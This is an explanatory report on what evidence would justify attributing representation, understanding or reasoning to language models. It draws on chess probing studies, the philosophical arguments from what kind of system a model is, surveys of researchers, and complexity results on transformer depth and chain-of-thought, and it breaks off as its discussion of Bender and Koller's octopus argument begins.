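# What evidence is needed to attribute representation, understanding or reasoning to AI systems

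## Three properties and how a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. People who study these systems disagree sharply about whether the systems' performance reflects abilities much like a person's or shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the two sides often mean different things by words like "reasoning", and so risk misunderstanding each other.

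Much of the argument is over three properties. A system *represents* something if it has an internal state that carries information about that thing, if it uses the state because it carries that information, and if the state can be wrong. It *understands* a domain if it grasps how things in it are related well enough to apply a concept correctly across varied uses. It *reasons* when it reaches a conclusion through intermediate steps that depend on one another, in a way that generalises to other content. These are working definitions, and fuller criteria follow with the evidence for each property.

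### A chess example

In chess, a *fork* is an attack by one piece on two enemy pieces at once. Suppose White has a knight on c7, and Black has the king on e8 and a rook on b8. A language model writes that the knight forks king and rook, that the king has to step out of check, and that White then takes the rook. Suppose also that a researcher can correctly read the position of every piece from the model's internal states. Each step of the analysis follows from the one before, but a knight on c7 doesn't attack b8, so there is no fork. The model encodes the position correctly and has produced something with the form of an argument, but it has misapplied the concept of a fork.

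That case is invented and should not be attributed in full to any one real model, but its parts have real counterparts. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model only to predict the next character in 16 million chess games written as text, without giving it a board or the rules. A simple classifier could read the contents of each square from the model's internal states with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. When Karvonen edited those internal states to remove a piece, 92% of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the edit.

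*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misapplied concept. The study split chess commentary by language models into small claims and checked them with chess software. One claim was that a queen on e4 attacked a bishop on b4, but the queen did not attack that square. Without access to chess tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8%. The errors were hard to spot from the prose. An older grading method, which uses a language model as the judge, gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary with errors in two of its three main claims.

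Using the right vocabulary is weak evidence too. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) looked at rook endings that GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, had tried to solve. The model found the right move in 9.2% of cases when its explanation named a theme typical of such endings, and in 14.3% when it didn't. With only 56 puzzles, the difference means little, but it doesn't support the idea that the model is more likely to solve a puzzle when it names the theme.

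Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) built *ChessQA*, a set of 3,500 chess questions, and found that GPT-5 sometimes gave a sound analysis but the wrong final move.

Hebbar and colleagues found that the strongest models seldom misplace a piece on the current board, but that their imagined lines of play become inconsistent after several moves. With real errors like these, the text alone isn't enough to tell whether a model failed to keep track of the position or failed to reason about it. Language models can still play chess despite such errors. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates a rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster.

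### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each word here is probably one token, but a rare word might split into several. Karvonen's chess model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens, one for each character used to write out a game. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "keys" is the same whether the text is about cabinets or pianos.

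The vectors now pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers on. Training determines the weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers that the network computes for this particular sentence are its *activations*, and Karvonen's classifier read these. The larger of his two models has 16 layers, uses 512 numbers per token between layers, and has about 50 million adjustable values, so it is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot.

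So far nothing connects "keys" with the words after it. That is the job of *attention*, the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In each layer, the vector at one position takes in information from the positions before it, in proportion to how relevant the network computes them to be. Leaving out some detail, the update at position $i$ is

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

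where $h_i$ is the current vector, $v_j$ is the information on offer from position $j$, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. At "cabinet", the network can put a large weight on "keys" and so bring over the fact that the subject is plural. Several *attention heads* do this side by side in every layer, and each can come to track a different relation between words, such as the one between a verb and its subject.

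At the top of the stack, the model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is". The software picks a token from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A chatbot produces a long answer by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

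### Training

The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the network processes text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction, called the *loss*, is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it gave "are" only 0.05, the loss is 3.0. An algorithm then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody programs in a definition of a subject, but a network that tracks subjects will have a lower loss over many sentences like this one.

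The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given the prompt "Complete this sentence: The keys to the cabinet", it may well write another exercise instead of completing the sentence. Developers make the model usable through *post-training*. They train it on examples of requests with good responses, then adjust it towards the kinds of response that people rank higher.

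The most advanced models get further training that teaches them to write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a common version of this training, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and change the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. Given our sentence, such a model might first write that the subject is "keys", which is plural, and then answer "are".

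A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed amount of computation, but every token of the trace goes back into the input, so later passes can build on earlier ones. This can let the model solve problems that need many steps in sequence. When Wen and colleagues switched the mode on for GPT-5, its score on their chess questions rose from 44.0% to 79.3%. That result doesn't show whether the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

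### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to reasoning tests. *Performance* is what a system does on particular test items, and *competence* is the underlying capacity that the items should reveal. Performance is always fallible evidence of competence, since a system can do well without the capacity or do badly despite having it.

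A model that completes "The key to the cabinet" with "is" may have identified the subject, or it may have made the verb agree with the nearest noun, which is also singular. "The keys to the cabinet" is a better test because the first method gives "are" and the second gives "is". Linguists include "cabinet" to distinguish between the two methods.

Even the better test fails if its items, or close variants of them, are in the model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. Linguists have used the cabinet sentence for years, so it probably appears many times in any large model's training data, and the model could supply "are" from memory. Karvonen could rule this out for his chess model because he had the training data. He took 100 of the model's games at random, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the data. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's private data,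 but they can write new test items or train a small model on data they control. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment of the second kind, in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still made the verb agree when many words separated the two, which memory of similar sentences can't explain.

A success can also be due to something other than the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *harness* for the code around a model that builds its prompts and calls outside tools. When Hebbar and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 access to a chess engine, its score for spotting bad moves rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. They attribute the gain to the model's use of the engine's evaluations and don't claim that the model's own chess judgement improved.

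A system may also fail a test of a capacity it has, as a student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that language models also fail because of *auxiliary factors*, which are causes of failure that are not part of the capacity being tested. One kind is an extra demand made by the test. For example, a model asked whether "The keys to the cabinet is" is grammatical has to apply the notion of grammaticality and give a verdict, as well as be sensitive to agreement. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" avoids this extra demand. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, the probabilities are the natural place to look for competence and the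 prompted answers for performance. That seems reasonable for grammar, but it's much less obvious what the equivalent measurement would be for a chess plan.

The form of the input can also cause failures. Models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about the model's cognitive capacities. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), Kim, Sheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the state of a chessboard after a given move. It scored 47.4% when the board was laid out as a grid of characters, but only 3.9% when the same positions were given in the compact one-line notation that chess programs use. A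 tester who had tried only the one-line notation would have concluded that the model can hardly update a board.

A model's defender can always think of some excuse for a failure. *Deflating Deflationism* allows one to credit a model with a capacity despite a failure only if something explains the failure better than the absence of the capacity. The natural way to test such an explanation is to change the suspected factor and keep the task the same. Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to their chess questions, and scores rose significantly, so the earlier failures were partly due to misreading the position. By the same standard, Kim and colleagues' result is mixed evidence, because the friendlier notation improved performance a lot but the model still scored under 50%.

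### Evidence from before and after training

Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into facts available before training starts (the architecture, learning objective and data) and facts about the trained model (its behaviour and internal processing).

The first family can settle some questions. For instance, mathematicians can prove that a certain kind of transformer cannot solve a certain class of problem in one pass, however it is trained. Similarly, someone who holds the philosophical position that a word gets its meaning only through contact with the world will have a view about text-only models before anyone has built one. For many questions, though, these facts only establish what is possible. In the case of the cabinet sentence, the architecture lets the network draw on "keys", the objective rewards it for doing so, and the data contains plenty of sentences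 where doing so would improve its predictions. All of this would also be true of a network that ended up copying the number of the nearest noun.

Telling the two networks apart requires testing their behaviour or examining their internals. A network can behave correctly for the wrong reason, as above, and information that a researcher finds in its activations may play no part in producing its answer. Outsiders can question a commercial chatbot but can't see its activations. Karvonen had the architecture, the training objective, all 16 million games and the finished network, but he still had to train the classifier to find out whether the network represented the board.

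## Arguments from what kind of system it is

Plenty of people think they can answer questions like this without training a classifier. They know that a chatbot predicts tokens, or that it is a machine, and conclude that it can't understand anything. An *inference from kind* of this sort has two premises and a conclusion:

1. S is a system of kind K.
2. Nothing of kind K has property P.
3. So S lacks P.

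If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Most of the problems are with premise 2, though premise 1 also needs care. ChatGPT is a next-token predictor, a neural network, a computer program and a chatbot with extensive post-training, and an argument that works for one of these kinds may fail for another.

### What could support the second premise

One way to make premise 2 true is to define "thinking" as something only humans do, which rules out machines. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, accept that this is logically valid but find it too restrictive to be useful. Researchers once attributed emotion and self-awareness only to humans, and animal research gained a lot when they stopped. Such a definition also doesn't help predict a model's behaviour, since two people could disagree about whether the model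 "thinks" in this sense and still agree about everything it will do.

It is more useful to define a kind of system by how it works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. If reasoning requires intermediate steps that depend on one another, Blockhead doesn't reason, however clever its replies. But language models are not this kind of system. They memorise some passages word for word, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge, but they also produce text that isn't in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

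An impossibility argument makes the stronger claim that nothing built or trained in a certain way could have the property. Examples include proofs about what a transformer can compute in one pass, and the claim that a system trained only on text can't connect words with things. Millière and Buckner summarise another example, by Stoljar and Zhang (2025). Stoljar and Zhang argue that all of a language model's evidence is about words, such as how probable "bananas" is in a given context, and that it would be irrational to draw conclusions about actual bananas from that evidence. Since they hold that thought has to be rational to count as thought, they conclude that a language model can't think about bananas, though it might still think about words. The argument is less compelling if a model's internal states can represent things other than words, which is a question for experiment.

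No test result can overturn a successful impossibility argument, but the argument covers only systems that meet its assumptions. For example, a limit on what a network can do in one forward pass doesn't automatically apply to a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before answering.

The last kind of support is the argument from experience that because earlier chatbots didn't understand, this one probably doesn't either. The argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the earlier chatbots and the new one. Even a single model's results in one mode may not carry over to another. GPT-5 did far better on Wen and colleagues' chess questions with its reasoning mode on, so anyone who had generalised from its score with the mode off would have badly underestimated it.

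### "Just" predicting the next token

People often give no support for premise 2. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, collect examples from journalists and AI researchers, including Gary Marcus's description of language models as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". The speaker describes the machinery, more or less correctly, and then adds "just" or "only" without giving a reason. But a correct description of what something is made of can leave out other facts about it, as when a hundred-dollar bill is described as dyed linen and cotton.

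Millière and Buckner call one version of this the *redescription fallacy*. Developers pretrain language models to predict the next token, and people infer that this is all the models do and that they therefore can't reason. Millière and Buckner say this inference ignores post-training, which optimises models for other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

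The point about post-training is the weaker of the two. A chatbot still produces its answers one predicted token at a time, so a sceptic can accept everything about post-training and still object that the system only predicts the next token. The other point applies even to a base model, because the objection confuses what a network is trained to do with how it does it. A network that finds the subject of "The key to the cabinet" and one that copies the nearest noun are both next-token predictors, so we can't tell from that label which one keeps track of subjects.

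Hussain and colleagues discuss the same habit under the name "Justaism", which they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One of the two forms they distinguish, "It's just a next-token predictor", assumes that a simple training objective must produce a simple system. They reply that natural selection also has a simple objective, roughly to leave as many descendants as possible, so by the same logic humans are "just 'next-child producers'". They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because our ancestors may have had a richer environment than text provides, and competition for resources may have favoured cognition in a way that prediction doesn't. The analogy refutes the general rule that simple objectives produce only simple systems, but it isn't evidence that next-token prediction produces understanding. Their separate argument for that is that people with goals wrote most of the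 training text, so a model that could work out those goals would predict the text better. This is a reason to expect training to favour such a model, but it doesn't show that training has produced one.

The other form is "It's just a machine". Its strongest version repeats the argument by definition. A milder version allows that a machine might think but demands very good evidence, because people see minds in even the simplest programs. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite bias and tend to regard human abilities as too special to share with other systems. They recommend saying exactly which ability is in question and how to test for it.

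A more careful sceptic might add the missing premise that token prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever object that nobody has shown this and that showing it would be an enormous task. They add that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic seems able to avoid both problems by describing what needs explaining in neutral terms, for example that the model outputs "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. The sceptic can then argue that this can be explained without attributing understanding to the model.

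### Explaining the behaviour away

*Deflating Deflationism* examines this more careful strategy. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the question is where Sally will look for it. A correct answer from a language model looks like evidence that it can keep track of what someone else believes. A *debunking argument* is an attempt to dismiss this evidence on the grounds that training on vast amounts of text and next-token prediction are enough to account for the answer.

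*Deflating Deflationism* argues that this works only if the two explanations compete and the debunking one is better. Often they don't compete. Most people accept that an action can be explained both by neurons and by what the person wanted. Likewise, filling in the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic task. Where the explanations do compete, the debunking one may be simpler but uninformative. "It predicts tokens" would be just as true if the model failed the Sally-Anne test. By contrast, a model that tracks beliefs should also pass a reworded test, while one that matches the question to familiar examples may well fail. These two hypotheses can be tested against each other, and both are compatible with token prediction.

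The same paper accepts that debunking sometimes works. For example, training text is full of people describing their experiences, so we can plausibly explain why a model produces such descriptions without supposing that it has any experiences.

Titus (2024) makes a better case for the sceptic. According to Millière and Buckner, Titus argues that sensitivity to the statistical properties of text explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Because this argument compares two explanations, it doesn't commit the redescription fallacy. However, the statistics of how people use words contain a lot of information about what the words mean, so a model might become sensitive to meaning by learning those statistics. The two explanations predict different answers in cases where the usual answer is wrong.

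*Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to a surgeon, who says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash, as Titus's explanation would predict. But people also make this kind of mistake. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. So the riddle is good evidence that statistical association produced that particular answer, but much weaker evidence that it produces all of a model's answers.

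Some debunkers go further and argue that a system's history rules out understanding. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that a model may learn to represent what people intend, particularly when developers train it on human preferences. It adds that cognitive science hasn't established which histories are necessary for understanding. However, cognitive science hasn't shown that history is irrelevant either.

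### The Chinese Room

The most famous argument from kind dates from 1980, when the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules for matching symbols with symbols and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese. But he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so, he argued, running a program can't be enough for understanding. He later argued more formally that programs consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, that minds have meanings, and that such rules can't produce meanings by themselves.

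Searle's critics have several replies, and he answered the main ones himself:

- The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then host a second process, and that its understanding needn't be available to him.
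- The *robot reply* is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols.
- The *brain simulator reply* is to have the program copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the symbols with water pipes and valves, and said that neither the man working the valves nor the pipes would understand anything.
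- The *other minds reply* is that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, and should do the same for machines. Searle said that his question was what understanding is, and that how we detect it in others is a separate matter.

The thought experiment depends on our intuitions about a man whose job is hard to imagine. To produce one character, even Karvonen's tiny chess network needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 50 million adjustable values, which would take a man doing one per second more than a year and a half. Searle can reply that speed makes no difference to the principle. That seems right, but the principle then needs support from something other than our intuitions about the man.

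Even if the argument works, it shows only that running the right program isn't enough for understanding, which is less than people often suppose. Searle thought that brains are machines and that they think. Concluding that a chatbot doesn't understand requires the further premise that nothing else about it could provide understanding. Searle would have accepted that premise, but the room doesn't establish it. He also assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at any task.

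### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a more moderate reason for caution. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and can check his answer on a map or argue about it. The chatbot's core is a model of which words tend to follow which. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

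He distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model has beliefs. The question makes sense for the whole system, but he thinks a simple chatbot has no beliefs because it can't check its words against the world or against other speakers. He explicitly leaves open whether a system based on a language model could one day deserve words like "believes". He thinks that depends on whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works. A chatbot that can search the web or run code meets some of the conditions that his 2022 example doesn't.

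Shanahan does make one much stronger claim, that no mechanism in a bare model can be sensitive to whether the text it predicts is true, because the model has no access to anything outside the text. This looks doubtful, at least for chess, since Karvonen's network was trained only on text and its internal states still tracked where the pieces were. Shanahan could reply that the written moves of a chess game completely determine the position, whereas text about Rwanda doesn't determine where Rwanda is, however much of it there is.

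### Mistakes in the other direction

Descartes thought that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, though even the dullest people can. If he had been right, a good conversation would prove that the speaker had a mind. This is also an inference from kind: S talks fluently, everything that talks fluently thinks, so S thinks. Experience supported the second premise as long as people were the only fluent speakers.

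In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a user typed and replied with stock phrases. Users still credited it with knowledge and insight. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, describe this *Eliza effect* and warn that it can affect researchers too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program "understanding" and then believing the name. The label "reasoning model" carries the same risk. OpenAI described its o1 models as ones that "think before they answer". A user can reliably infer from the label only that developers trained the model to write a reasoning trace first, which is a fact about what kind of system it is.

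*Deflating Deflationism* is more sympathetic to the ordinary user. It recommends attributing some mental states to language models by default, at least undemanding ones such as beliefs, unless there is a good reason not to, and it accepts that there is such a reason in ELIZA's case. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would sound like people whether or not they had the abilities that fluent writers usually have. Their fluency is therefore weaker evidence of those abilities than the fluency of a stranger's letters would be.

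Another mistake is to generalise from one small network to all language models. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on moves from games of Othello. When they changed its internal record of a square, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner take this as evidence of what language models could do in principle, but say it is more controversial whether commercial models do anything similar with the real world. Sceptics also cite single networks. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes one that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but Vafa argues that the world models of such systems often fail closer inspection.

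The sceptic's claim that no next-token predictor can represent anything but text applies to every such system, so one good counterexample refutes it. Othello-GPT therefore weakens that claim more than the Manhattan network weakens the believer's. The Manhattan network's poor map doesn't show that all such networks have poor maps, and few believers claim that every next-token predictor has a good one. But Othello-GPT doesn't show whether GPT-5 has a good map either.

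### Kind as a starting point

What a system is can still count for something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the system has the property and $E$ is a test result, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

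Suppose, for illustration, that someone estimates a 5% probability that a system has the property, based on what kind of system it is. That is odds of 1 to 19. The system then passes a test that 80% of systems with the property would pass, but only 4% of systems without it. A pass is 20 times more likely if the system has the property, so the odds become 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. Passing a second test, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 95%.

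The numbers are invented, but they help locate the disagreements. If the test questions may have been in the training data, a system without the property might pass 40% of the time instead of 4%, and the same result would raise the probability from 5% to only about 10%. The effect is similar if Titus is right, because good answers are then likely even without a grasp of meaning. For Searle, the room would give the same answers whether or not anything in it understood, so the ratio is 1 and no conversation, however long, changes the probability. Shanahan's caution mostly affects the starting probability. An impossibility argument needs to be very strong, because anyone who accepts it starts at zero, and no evidence can raise the probability from there.

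An assessment can also start from the same prior for every kind of system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) gave humans, chickens, ELIZA and 2024 language models the same prior probability of being conscious, centred on 1/6, and then updated it using ratings of each system. Experts rated the language models and chickens, and the researchers supplied their own answers for humans and ELIZA.

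### What researchers think

Philosophers and cognitive scientists who have examined the bare argument from kind, "it predicts words, so it can't understand", seem to widely judge it weak. Millière and Buckner, Hussain and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever, and *Deflating Deflationism* all reject it. But these writers chose to write about what is wrong with the argument, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion, and they don't agree on much else. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, while Hussain and colleagues take no position on whether language models have cognition.

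Searle, Bender and Koller, Stoljar and Zhang, and Titus all argue that language models, or programs in general, lack understanding or thought about the world. Millière and Buckner report that Krakauer (2025) reserves "representation" for a demanding ability that belongs to conscious, deliberate thought, which excludes language models from the start. Hussain and colleagues say they aren't criticising Searle or Bender and Koller, whose arguments they regard as substantive.

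Surveys of researchers show a more even split. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. They were surveyed in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. All had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field, and they made up about 5% of the people who met that criterion. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

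The statement allowed for unlimited data and computing power, so the other 49% were rejecting text-only models in general, not just the models of 2022. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement was about models that could also use data such as images or sensor readings. The survey left "understand" undefined, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the text-only statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers on the two continents read the same papers, so the gap probably comes more from what they meant by the word, or from their background assumptions, than from evidence about the models.

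Højer and colleagues collected 303 complete survey responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from volunteers, mostly academics, in fields including language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. About 71% disagreed with the statement "Current LLM-based systems are intelligent", but only about a third chose language understanding when asked what current systems lack, while 59% chose reasoning. About 60% disagreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports another survey, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up existing systems would produce artificial general intelligence, but a system could understand a good deal without being generally intelligent.

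None of these surveys included a question on whether a system's kind is a good reason to deny that it understands, so they can't show how many researchers accept the inference. Højer and colleagues did ask which existing tests measure intelligence adequately, and 62% of respondents thought none do. Among the tests, those of generalisation were chosen most often, by 37%.

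## What architecture and training can establish

Some facts about a type of system support conclusions about what it can do, if an argument connects the fact to the conclusion. The claim that a system "only predicts tokens" lacks such an argument. Facts more likely to support such conclusions are that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, learned from text, and has limited storage capacity.

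### Computation in a single pass

A transformer with 32 layers does 32 rounds of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, which makes transformers fast to train. A longer prompt increases the computation in each round but doesn't add rounds.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what this implies by comparing transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of logic gates that each check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. If the input has $n$ tokens and the transformer's numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits, a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute whatever the transformer computes in one pass, and the number of gates it needs grows at most polynomially in $n$. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. *Transformers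 in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

To get an impossibility result, we also need a problem outside TC⁰. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups, $n$ times in all, and asks where each cup ended up. Computer scientists generally believe that no family of constant-depth threshold circuits solves this for every $n$, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is usually written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ contains the problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. The cup problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ if anything in NC¹ does. If the two classes were equal, the argument would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that the argument applies only when $n$ is large enough, and that a transformer may solve such problems easily when $n$ is small.

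### Following a chain of links

Suppose a prompt lists who hired whom at a company. Ada hired Ben, Ben hired Cal, and so on through Dee, Eli, Fay, Gus and Hal to Ida, with many other chains mixed in. The task is to name the person eight links above Ida.

The obvious method takes eight sequential steps. A transformer can do it in fewer rounds because it processes all the positions at once. In round 1, each person's position looks up who hired that person. In each later round, each position copies the result from the position of the person it last found, which doubles the number of hiring links it has traced.

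| Round | Links covered | Found at Ida | Found at Gus | Found at Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Hal | Fay | Dee |
| 2 | 2 | Gus | Eli | Cal |
| 3 | 4 | Eli | Cal | Ada |
| 4 | 8 | Ada | | |

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version with letters. In "baebcabebdea", the last "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The last "b" before that "b" is followed by "c", so two hops give "c". They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, which is five layers for eight hops. Networks they trained with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, which matches the formula. With 32 layers, the formula allows about two billion hops, more than any prompt contains.

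A similar shortcut works for the cups, because the network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs. A formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) implies that 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 262,000. Some of these constructions are impractical. The paper's method for deciding whether a path connects two points works for graphs of 128 points with 32 layers, but it needs about two million blank tokens in the prompt. Even when a method is possible in theory, training may never produce a network that uses it.

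Doubling also requires that each position can do its share of the work before the question appears. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied chains where this fails. It is as if each employee had several bosses, and a list at the end of the prompt gave the boss to follow at each step. Gus's position can't use that list, because attention gives a position no access to later text. Chen and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a network with $L$ layers can't follow $L$ such steps on long inputs unless it is very wide.

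The theorem doesn't predict which prompts a real model will fail on. It covers only networks in which the number of attention heads, times the size of each head, times the bits per number, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $L$ is the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, and every working network exceeds it.

### Writing steps down

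Once a model has written "Hal" after the question, it only has to look up who hired Hal, and it reaches Ada after eight such steps. Each written token adds a pass through the model, so longer text allows a longer chain of computations in which each depends on the one before. Even a one-layer transformer can solve Chen and colleagues' problem if it is allowed to write $L$ steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the number of steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. Allowing on the order of $\log n$ steps adds little, and their 2025 paper shows that it adds nothing beyond TC⁰. A number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough to solve the cups problem. With polynomially many steps, a somewhat idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

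He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on shuffles of five objects with 60 possible outcomes. Networks with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles in a single pass. Networks trained to write down each intermediate arrangement gave the right answer at every length up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. So the written steps helped because they carried intermediate results forward, giving the network more rounds of computation, while filler only added positions to work with.

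He et al. also gave the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model. It solved 62% of the four-step shuffles when it wrote out its reasoning, but no more than 3% when it didn't. They interpret this as fitting their theory, but the model is unlikely to have failed because it had too few layers, since their own two-layer networks could handle about eight steps. More likely, Qwen3-32B didn't learn in training to solve such problems in one pass. Even with its full reasoning written out, it solved at most 7.5% of shuffles longer than eight steps.

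*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. A single pass can't do this for an unlimited number of steps, so the paper argues that researchers should evaluate written traces. But reasoning, as this report uses the term, only requires steps that depend on one another and that generalise, and four rounds of doubling could meet that requirement. The depth limit therefore restricts only how long a dependent computation one pass can complete. It's evidence against the claim that a model can reliably solve arbitrarily long serial problems without writing anything, but not evidence that the model can't reason at all or that it lacks representations or understanding.

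### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

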